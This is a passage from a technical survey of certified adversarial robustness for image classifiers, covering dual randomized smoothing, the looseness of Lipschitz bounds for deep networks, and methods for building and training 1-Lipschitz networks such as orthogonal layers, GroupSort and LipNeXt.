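Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide each image into two smaller ones. From every 2-by-2 block of pixels, one sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal and the other takes the rest. Separate classifiers vote on noisy copies of each, and the system adds up their vote shares. If these are p₁ and p₂ for the winning class, the certified radius is

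R = (σ/√2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

An attacker can overturn the result only if the ℓ2 norms of the changes to the two halves add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The ℓ2 norm of the whole change is smallest when the two norms are equal, which gives the factor 1/√2.

If the vote on each half is as decisive as the vote on the whole image would be, splitting makes the radius √2 times larger. This requires the two halves to carry redundant information. For a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves, each half's Φ⁻¹(p) is smaller by a factor of √2, which exactly cancels the gain. Splitting also leaves the dependence on dimension unchanged and only raises Wu and colleagues' limit from about 5σ to 7σ.

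At a radius of 0.5, Xia and colleagues report these certified accuracies for the best noise level they tried:

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, whole | CIFAR-10, split | ImageNet, whole | ImageNet, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 42.4% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| Also trained to agree across noisy copies | 57.2% | 59.2% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.8% | 67.9% | 46.2% | 53.4% |

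The largest gains, in the last row, are the least certain. To get them, Xia and colleagues rejoined the noisy halves before denoising, assuming that an adversarial perturbation hardly affects the denoiser. A change to one half can then influence the vote on the other, which the proof does not account for. The ImageNet results come from 500 images. Their 46.2% baseline is also far below the 71% that Carlini and colleagues certified with a stronger classifier, so the gain might be smaller for the best systems.

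### A different σ for each image

Some images remain recognisable in heavy noise and others don't, so using a single noise level σ certifies a smaller radius than possible for the first kind and reduces accuracy on the second. But if σ depends on the image, a perturbation could change σ as well as the vote. Sun and colleagues, whose unrelated method is also called dual randomised smoothing, proved that the usual certified radius remains valid as long as σ is constant within that distance of the image.

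A second smoothed network chooses σ from a short list by majority vote. The certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, so neither the chosen σ nor the predicted class changes within it, except with the permitted failure probability, which is split equally between the networks. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1. Some earlier methods had to store a region for every image they had processed, while another allowed σ to vary only very slightly.

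Their ImageNet results show certified accuracy by radius. Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

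Sun and colleagues' method improves on Multiscale at the middle radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better still at every radius up to 1.5, without the fine-tuning that both adaptive methods received. The adaptive methods' advantage is that a single system also certifies some images at a radius of 2.0, which σ = 0.5 cannot do with 10,000 noisy copies.

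## Why Lipschitz bounds of ordinary deep networks are vacuous

If the defender knows a network's Lipschitz constant, one run is enough to certify the network's own prediction, whereas smoothing takes thousands of runs and certifies only the majority vote. Most image classifiers have such a constant even if nobody trained them to be robust, so in principle one could certify them as they are. In practice, the upper bounds that anyone can calculate on a deep network's constant are so large that the certified radius is far below the smallest change an image file can record. Even the exact constant would certify very little, because small adversarial perturbations do change these networks' predictions.

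### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores that a network gives an image x. In the ℓ2 norm, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

holds for every input x and every perturbation δ. Suppose the network predicts class A, B is any other class, and the perturbation changes the scores by a list of amounts Δ. For a given size ‖Δ‖, the gap between A and B closes fastest when A loses ‖Δ‖/√2, B gains ‖Δ‖/√2 and all other scores stay the same. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · ‖Δ‖, which is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. As long as this is less than the margin, the prediction can't change, so the certified radius is

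R = margin / (√2 · L)

For example, if L = 1 and the margin is 1, R is 0.71. The smoothing certificate has a 2 in place of the √2 because it bounds the change in each class's score separately, whereas L bounds the change in the whole list of scores.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that rescaling all the scores leaves this radius unchanged, because the margin and L change by the same factor.

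### Multiplying the layers

It is much easier to find the constant of one layer than of a whole network. A linear layer Wx + b changes its output by Wδ, and the length of Wδ is at most the spectral norm ‖W‖ times the length of δ. ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, never moves two inputs further apart. Neither does max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. A change that passes through K layers can therefore grow by at most the product of their spectral norms:

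L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

Szegedy and colleagues derived this product bound in 2013 and calculated the factors for AlexNet, which has five convolution layers and three fully connected ones:

| Layer | Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Conv. 4 | Conv. 5 | Full 1 | Full 2 | Full 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest magnification | 2.75 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 | 11 | 3.12 | 4 | 4 |

None of these looks extreme, but their product is about 790,000, even without AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have factors of their own. With a margin of 10, the certified radius is about 9 × 10⁻⁶. Changing a single pixel value by one brightness step has an ℓ2 size of 0.004, more than 400 times that radius. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet had an average ℓ2 size of about 2.5, nearly 300,000 times the radius. The bound is correct, but the smallest adversarial perturbation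 could still have almost any size between the certified radius and 2.5. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial perturbations exist, although a small one would rule them out.

The number of layers matters more than any single factor. With a margin of 10 and 50 layers that all have the same spectral norm, the product bound gives:

| Spectral norm of each layer | Bound on L | Certified radius |
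|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1.5 | 6 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.1 | 117 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |

The last row is unrealistic, since a network whose layers don't magnify changes would also have a much smaller margin. But in the table, layers that magnify changes by only 10% each reduce the radius by a factor of more than 100.

The power method is the usual way to calculate a spectral norm. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats until the vector settles on the direction that W magnifies most. The matrix of a convolution layer is usually too large to write out, but *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) showed that the automatic differentiation used in training can do the same multiplication. The power method approaches the norm from below, so Brau and colleagues warn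 that stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. They recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration.

### Why the product is too large

The product bound assumes that the change reaches every layer in the direction that layer magnifies most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But together they return any pair of positive inputs unchanged, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Fifty layers that alternate like this have a product bound of about 10¹⁵ but still a Lipschitz constant of 1.

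The bound is exact only if the ReLU step after each layer turns that layer's most magnified direction into the one that the next layer magnifies most. ReLU can do little to align them, because it only passes or blocks each value. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if the two directions are random and the layers are wide, even the best choice of which values to pass achieves only 1/π (about 32%) of full alignment. If each layer also magnified one direction far more than all others, the bound would be too large by a factor of π per ReLU step, or about 100 for a network with five linear layers. In real networks the directions aren't random and several may be magnified almost equally, so misalignment alone probably inflates the bound by less than this.

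Inactive units are another source of error. A ReLU unit passes nothing on while its input is negative, but the product bound counts it anyway. The absolute value function is a simple example, since two units can represent it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its weight matrices, [1, −1]ᵀ and [1, 1], each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound on its Lipschitz constant is 2. The true constant is 1, because only one of the hidden units is active at a time. A stack of k copies still computes |x|, so its true constant is also 1, but its product bound is 2ᵏ.

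Choosing better weights can't fix this. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that no ReLU network can represent |x| with a product bound below 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, even though |x| is never steeper than 1. They follow the network's output along a straight line and add the sizes of all the changes in its slope to the steepness at both ends. ReLU can't increase this total, so a network with a product bound of k has a total of at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the steepness at each end is 1, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A wave such as sin x is also never steeper than 1, but every oscillation adds to the total, so the product bound of a network that imitates it grows with the number of oscillations.

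For a network with one hidden layer, the same minimum holds in the ℓ2 norm. Let aᵢ be the weight into unit i and cᵢ the weight out of it. To produce a slope of 1 on the right and −1 on the left, the products cᵢ|aᵢ| must add up to 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can't exceed the product of the two layers' norms, so that product is at least 2. Because the product bound is loose, training a network to keep it small also rules out functions whose actual Lipschitz constant is acceptable.

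### Tighter bounds and their limits

A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so a better bound can look for the worst pattern of active units. For a network with one hidden layer this is

L ≤ max over s of ‖W₂ · diag(s) · W₁‖

where s contains a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Twenty hidden units already have about a million patterns, and the number doubles with every further unit. Scaman and Virmaux proved that calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network this shallow, so no method is likely to be both exact and fast on every network.

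Their own method, SeqLip, treats each ReLU step separately. It divides the magnification of each inner layer between the steps before and after it, finds the worst pattern of active units for each step, and multiplies the results. On ten-layer networks or smaller, it compares with the product bound as follows:

| Network | Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
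| Fully connected, two inputs | 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| Fully connected, two inputs | 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| Fully connected, two inputs | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| Fully connected, two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

The last column is close to the true constant for the two-input networks, because a fine grid can cover the whole plane. For the convolutional networks it is only a lower bound. From four to ten layers, the product bound of the fully connected networks grows almost 600-fold, while the steepest slope grows less than threefold. SeqLip reduces the bound by a factor of up to eight, but it still multiplies one number per step, so it also grows quickly with depth.

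On AlexNet, SeqLip reduced the bound from 36 million to about 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux used different weights from Szegedy and colleagues. For layers this wide, SeqLip has to search for the worst pattern by gradient ascent and keep only the 200 strongest directions of each layer, so the lower figure is an approximation, not a strict bound.

Searching over patterns also includes ones that no input can produce. The function

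x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

simply returns its input, so its constant is 1. With both units active its slope would be 2, and the search reports 2, although x and −x can't both be positive. Huster and colleagues similarly found that a bound over two layers at once is exact for |x| but twice too large for another simple function whose units are never active together. For functions that oscillate, it can still be too large by any factor.

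LipSDP, a method that ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, build on, avoids listing patterns. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by a, its output changes by some amount b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) can't be negative. LipSDP gives each unit i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest L for which

‖ΔF‖² + 2 · Σ λᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ L² · ‖δ‖²

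holds for all possible values of δ and of the output changes bᵢ. Here ΔF is the change in the scores. Since the sum can't be negative, ‖ΔF‖ is then at most L‖δ‖. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably.

For |x|, the best weights are λ = 1 for both units, and the bound is exactly 1. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the bound is still 2, because each inequality concerns a single unit and none rules out both units being active together. The original version of LipSDP also allowed weights that connect different units, but later work found counterexamples to that version.

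The larger problem is computation time. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, it grows with the cube of the number of units, so ten times as many units take about a thousand times as long. Splitting the program into a separate condition for each layer makes it fast, but they prove that the best value for each layer is then the square of its spectral norm, so multiplying these values gives back the product bound.

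Another approach is to bound the Lipschitz constant only over inputs within a distance r of one image. Passing the range of possible pixel values through the network shows that some units are always active and others always inactive for these inputs, so the bound no longer has to allow for both states of those units. For example, if a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x is between 1 and 3, ReLU(−x) is always inactive and the product bound becomes exact. With a local constant L, the certified radius is the smaller of r and margin / (√2 · L). A larger r leaves more units that could be in either state, which raises the bound on L. The defender also has to repeat the calculation for every image, which gives up much of the speed advantage over smoothing.

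### Estimating the constant from samples

Measuring the network's steepness at particular inputs, however many, gives only a lower limit on L. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every class score with respect to every pixel value, and L is its largest spectral norm over all inputs, which may occur at an unmeasured input. A certificate needs an upper limit, because an L that is too small makes the certified radius too large.

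CLEVER (Weng et al., 2018) samples gradients around an image and uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest one. This gives a plausible estimate of the distance to the nearest error, even for large networks, but not a guaranteed bound. Ian Goodfellow objected the same year that CLEVER can greatly overestimate this distance when a network's gradients are masked. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, its gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, although its scores jump where a pixel's rounded value changes.

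Sampling can also miss the steepest region of an ordinary network. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, Scaman and Virmaux used simulated annealing, a randomised search, and found a slope of 5.8, compared with 17.1 on the grid. A radius calculated from the lower figure would be about three times too large. A network with 150,528 inputs has many more places where a search could miss a steep region.

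Lower bounds are still useful for judging how loose the upper bounds are. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, calculated both for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, during training on ImageNet. Their upper bound, the product bound, was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than their lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm over 200,000 of the images. Even before training, the product bound was around 10²⁷.

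They argue that the constant that matters for realistic images lies close to the lower limit. In a problem with two inputs and three classes, the largest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points covering the whole input area. The product bound was 389. For ResNet-18, a smaller ImageNet network, they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes with one another. Slopes were generally larger at the blends, but by less than a factor of two. Adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 training images also raised the lower limit only slightly.

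This is reasonable evidence about images similar to the ones they measured. It doesn't rule out steeper regions elsewhere, which L also has to cover. But even if the lower limit for ResNet-50 were too small by a factor of a million, the product bound would still be more than 30 orders of magnitude too large.

### Attention has no global constant

Attention layers, a common type of layer used in transformers, have no finite L. A transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and calculates the weights from products of pairs of tokens. How strongly the layer magnifies its input therefore depends partly on the input itself.

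The smallest case has two tokens of one number each, with all the layer's own weights equal to 1. Set the first token to 0 and the second to t. Both products are then 0, so the layer weights the tokens equally and its first output is t/2. Raising the first token by a small amount h shifts the weight on the second token from 1/2 to about 1/2 + ht/4, and the first output becomes approximately

t/2 + h · (1/2 + t²/4)

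The slope is 1/2 + t²/4, which grows without limit as t grows. For t = 2 it is 1.5, and for t = 100 it is about 2,500.

Pixel values can't exceed 1, so the slope over valid images is finite. But a proof would have to track how large the tokens can become in every layer, and the square in the slope probably makes that bound grow very quickly. Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which keeps tokens at a standard size. However, Brau and colleagues note that the factor by which it magnifies changes grows without limit as the numbers in a token become nearly equal. Khromov and Singh therefore reported only lower bounds for the vision transformer they trained on ImageNet.

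Some replacements for attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. One uses distances between tokens in place of products, but its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. As far as Brau and colleagues know, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why the exact constant would not rescue the network

A fast way to calculate L exactly would increase the certified radius of an ordinary network by many orders of magnitude. But the radius could never exceed the distance to the nearest error, which attacks have already shown to be small.

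Brau and colleagues plot this for one CIFAR-10 image and a ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network. The margin on the clean image is 10.2, but it falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. Spread evenly over the image, that is a third of a brightness step per pixel value. Since the margin can't fall faster than √2 · L, the network's constant must be at least

10.2 / (0.07 · √2) ≈ 103

and no correct certificate for this image can exceed 0.07, however good the estimate of L. For comparison, they show the same image with a network whose layers were constrained during training so that L is at most 1. Its certified radius is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ordinary network has a margin 30 times as large but is much easier to fool.

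This is only one image, and others may lie further from an error. But the exact L would usually certify a radius smaller than the true distance, because one constant has to allow for the steepest slope at any input. The radius equals the distance only if the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary.

Ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep its slopes small. When Khromov and Singh trained a small fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, the steepest slope at the training points grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. Some of this growth may be harmless, since the usual cross-entropy loss rewards larger scores, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the radius. But this scaling can't explain all the growth, because the slopes grew similarly with a squared-error loss, which gives the scores fixed targets.

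Making a network wider helps somewhat. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose until the network was just wide enough to fit all its training images, then fell as the network widened further. Khromov and Singh interpret the fall as a built-in tendency towards smoother functions, but it has not been enough to make large standard networks robust.

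The distances between images would allow much larger guarantees. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away from the nearest image of a different class. They proved that some function classifies these images correctly and keeps its answer under every perturbation smaller than half that distance, or 2.29. This includes every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255.

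Their function scores each input by its distance from the nearest known image of each class, so it would probably do badly on new images. The function shows only that the classes in the dataset don't overlap at this scale. A tighter bound can't move an ordinary network's decision boundary away from the images. Brau and colleagues point out that training has to do this, using a constraint that keeps L known and small and a loss that rewards large margins.

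## How networks are built with a small Lipschitz constant

The product bound is far too loose for an ordinary network, but it becomes useful once every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product is then at most 1 at any depth, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. For example, certifying an image to an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. Setting the limit at 1 does not in itself reduce the radius, since rescaling the scores leaves the radius unchanged.

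ReLU and max-pooling already have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so only the weight matrices, which ordinary training tends to enlarge, need to be constrained. Shrinking them all would satisfy the constraint but leave almost no margin between the class scores. The ideal is an orthogonal matrix (WᵀW = I), whose singular values all equal 1, so it rotates or reflects an input without changing its length.

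### A penalty on the weights

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. They add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, which is zero only if W is orthogonal. In practice, the penalty amounts to a correction after each training step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The correction changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, four successive corrections raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. The correction with this β is the simplest form of Björck orthonormalisation, a 1971 algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

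However, Parseval networks use much smaller corrections. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives β = 0.0003 as a common choice. At that rate, raising a singular value from 0.5 to 0.99 takes over 8,000 corrections, and the training steps in between keep changing the weights. Anil and colleagues found that the weights could end up far from orthogonal, although the corrections still had a useful smoothing effect. A defender can measure the spectral norms after training and multiply them, but small excesses above 1 compound quickly over many layers.

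### Weights from a formula

Most later methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and calculate the layer's weights from it with a formula whose output always satisfies the Lipschitz limit. Gradient descent updates θ by differentiating through the formula. After training, the defender can usually calculate the weights once and store them, so prediction takes no longer than in an ordinary network.

The Cayley transform is one such formula. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which cancels the symmetric part of θ, and then sets

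W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Take a 2 by 2 matrix θ with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). If t stands for the upper-right entry of A, multiplying out the formula gives W the rows

(1 − t², −2t) / (1 + t²) and (2t, 1 − t²) / (1 + t²)

With t = 0.5, the matrix has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which makes it a rotation by 53 degrees. It turns (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5. The matrix is a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan t for any values of θ that training produces.

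Other formulas turn the same θ into different weights:

| Formula | First row of W | Second row of W | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation, θ/‖θ‖ | 0.78, 0.39 | 0, 0.78 | 1 and 0.61 |
| AOL | 0.82, 0.38 | 0, 0.76 | 1 and 0.62 |
| Björck orthonormalisation | 0.97, 0.24 | −0.24, 0.97 | 1 and 1 |
| Matrix exponential, exp(θ − θᵀ) | 0.88, 0.48 | −0.48, 0.88 | 1 and 1 |
| Cayley transform | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1 and 1 |

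Miyato and colleagues proposed spectral normalisation in 2018. It divides θ by its largest singular value, estimated with the power method. AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) avoids that estimate by dividing each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ. This keeps the spectral norm of the rescaled matrix at or below 1, but the matrix is orthogonal only if the columns of θ are at right angles to one another.

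BRO (block reflector orthogonal layers) uses a θ with fewer columns than rows and sets

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

W reverses every direction that the columns of θ span and leaves directions orthogonal to them unchanged. When θ is the single column (2, 1), W is the reflection with rows (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

### An optimiser that keeps weights orthogonal

These formulas add computation to every training step, and several need a matrix inverse or a long series. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with orthogonal weights and change the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and η is the learning rate, the basic update is

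W ← W · exp( −(η/2) · (WᵀG − GᵀW) )

The matrix in the exponent is the negative of its transpose, so its exponential is a rotation, and an orthogonal matrix times a rotation is still orthogonal. When W is 2 by 2, each training step rotates it by a small angle.

Since the steps are small, Hu and colleagues replace the exponential with the first few terms of its series. For a small exponent A they use I + A + A²/2, which isn't quite a rotation. In the 2 by 2 case, with a turn of angle a, it stretches every vector by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8. At the largest step for which they use this form, the excess is about two parts in ten million. Because every step stretches, the excess accumulates, and 10,000 such steps would raise the spectral norm by 0.2%. To correct this, they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the training data. Every few steps, they also go back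 to an earlier W and apply only half of the accumulated change, which steadies the training.

With these shortcuts, each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications, and Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion weights. They used a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the calculation as well as on the theorem.

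### Why dividing by the spectral norm is not enough

The certified radius equals the true distance to the nearest error only if the margin falls at the maximum allowed rate on the way there, so a good 1-Lipschitz network needs a slope close to that maximum.

Spectral normalisation limits only the largest singular value. In the example above, the smaller one is 0.61, so a signal that falls along the weaker direction in each of ten such layers shrinks to 0.7% of its original size. The gradient shrinks in the same way as it passes back from the scores to the image, which is why this problem is called gradient attenuation. Spectral normalisation allows all the singular values to be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens in practice.

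Orthogonal weights remove this loss but not the one that ReLU causes by blocking the gradient through inactive units. If half the units in each layer are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over all of them, the gradient's length falls by a factor of √2 per layer, which leaves 3% after ten layers. The only way to avoid this loss is to keep the units active, but then ReLU returns its input unchanged and the layer is linear.

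Anil and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It covers networks in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each value separately. If the gradient of such a network's single output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is a linear function. An image classifier doesn't need a slope of exactly 1 everywhere, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful ReLU networks. But the same conflict appeared when they trained networks on MNIST with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The ReLU network's steepest slopes were closer to 8, and up to about 10% of its units were active for every image, so those units acted linearly.

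### Sorting in place of ReLU

Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns both (3, −1) and (−1, 3) into (3, −1). Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the gradient's length, but it is nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input.

A network with the MaxMin activation can represent |x| with a product bound equal to its true Lipschitz constant, 1. The first layer multiplies x by 1/√2 and by −1/√2, MaxMin puts the larger result first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. For x = −2, the sorted pair is (1.41, −1.41), which gives 2. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. For a plain ReLU network with one hidden layer that represents |x|, the product bound is at least 2.

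One of their experiments separates the effect of the weights from that of the activation. They trained small 1-Lipschitz networks to score real CIFAR-10 images as high as possible and images from a generative network as low as possible. The difference between the average scores was:

| Weights | ReLU | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| Björck orthonormalisation | 1.39 | 2.08 |

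Each change helps on its own, and together they nearly double the difference. The difference measures how much of the permitted slope a network can use, not how well it classifies, but a classifier's margin depends on the same slope.

Larger groups can represent some functions more compactly. On an artificial task with 512 inputs, where a perfect 1-Lipschitz function would score 1, seven-layer networks reached 0.49 with ReLU, 0.88 with MaxMin and 1.00 when they sorted whole layers. But Anil and colleagues found that sorting whole layers often makes training harder.

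### Which functions these networks can represent

Constraining every layer of a MaxMin network need not rule out more functions than constraining only the network as a whole. Anil and colleagues proved that, on any closed and bounded set of inputs, MaxMin networks with every layer constrained can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired.

The proof requires the family of networks to have two properties. First, for any two inputs, and any two output values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some network in the family must produce those values at those inputs. A linear function can do this. Second, for any two networks f and g in the family, the family must also contain max(f, g) and min(f, g). Placing f and g side by side and sorting their two outputs produces both functions. The conclusion then follows from a variant of the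 Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating functions.

The theorem doesn't cover the spectral-norm constraint that networks with ℓ2 certificates normally use, because its proof places networks side by side, which can raise the spectral norm above 1. If both networks start with the weights (1, 0), for example, the combined first layer has two identical rows and a spectral norm of √2. The proof avoids this problem by limiting each row of weights separately. Anil and colleagues left the spectral-norm case open, though in their experiments they hadn't found a 1-Lipschitz function that networks with this constraint failed to approximate.

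ReLU can achieve the same in a different kind of layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it:

x − τWᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

For a given pattern of active units, the slope of this layer is the matrix I − τWᵀSW, where S has a 1 on the diagonal for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. This matrix is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 1 − τ‖W‖² and 1. The limit on τ keeps them at or above −1, so the layer never magnifies a change in its input. With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer turns (x₁, x₂) into their maximum and minimum, so a residual ReLU layer can do what MaxMin does. Anil and colleagues' theorem about ReLU doesn't apply to it, because an inactive unit no longer blocks the signal. SLL, a widely used layer, has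 this residual form with AOL's scaling in place of τ.

Murari and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set if depth and width can grow. The theorem assumes a limit on the network as a whole but not on the first linear layer separately, so it doesn't cover published versions, which do limit that layer. A second theorem covers a new design that places extra linear layers between the residual ones, with explicit limits on every part and a fixed width of d + 3, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10.

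A classifier outputs one score per class, but Brau and colleagues know of no such result for 1-Lipschitz networks with several outputs. The theorems also don't show how many layers an accurate approximation needs or whether training would find it.

### Why convolutions are hard to constrain

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position. With 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, a 3-by-3 kernel has 36,864 weights, but the matrix of the whole operation has over four billion entries. Constraining the kernel as if it were the matrix doesn't work. For example, a one-dimensional kernel (0.71, 0.71) has length 1, yet it multiplies a constant signal by 1.41 and reduces an alternating signal to zero.

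If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. The whole convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are made orthogonal, using a method such as the Cayley transform or BRO. But the resulting spatial kernel is generally as large as the image, so the network has to apply the convolution in the frequency domain, which takes two Fourier transforms per layer, even at prediction time. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the matrix exponential and need no Fourier transform, but they have to sum the exponential's series again for every image.

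LipNeXt does without learned kernels. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. One can see why in one dimension, for a kernel much shorter than the image. Suppose its first and last nonzero weights are p and q, m positions apart. A convolution that preserves lengths has to turn single bright pixels at different positions into outputs at right angles to each other. Two pixels m positions apart give outputs that overlap at one point, where their product is pq. This isn't zero, so p and q must be the same weight. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. (Convolutions that mix several channels have more freedom, as the Cayley layers show.)

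A LipNeXt block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels one position up, another sixteenth down, and likewise left and right, with wrap-around. Leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a constant to each channel.
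5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

Mixing before the shift keeps successive blocks from always shifting the same features. Each block moves information by one position, so a deep stack can combine distant parts of the image. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because no channel then keeps a feature's original position.

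The absolute value in the last step preserves the length of the gradient, as sorting does. When applied to half the channels, it can represent the same functions as MaxMin, because rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one and rotating back sorts the pair. Applying it to three quarters of the channels gave 0.6 percentage points more clean accuracy than MaxMin, though the difference may be partly chance.

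### Training for a larger margin

A 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss can still have tiny margins. A certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2, and with two classes, softmax converts that margin to a probability of only 55% for the correct class. The loss is therefore almost the same whether or not the image has the certificate. To train for larger margins, the loss has to include the target radius ε, which corresponds to a margin of m = √2 · L · ε for a network with Lipschitz constant L.

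A loss that keeps enlarging the certified radii of images that already have this margin may limit the radii of harder nearby images of other classes. If two images of different classes lie a distance D apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than D, because otherwise some point between them would have two predictions.

In Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2018, the correct class has to win with a handicap. The loss subtracts m from its score before calculating the cross-entropy. Later versions also divide all the scores by a temperature t and multiply the loss by t. With two classes, the strength with which this loss pushes the margin M upwards is

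1 / (1 + exp((M − m)/t))

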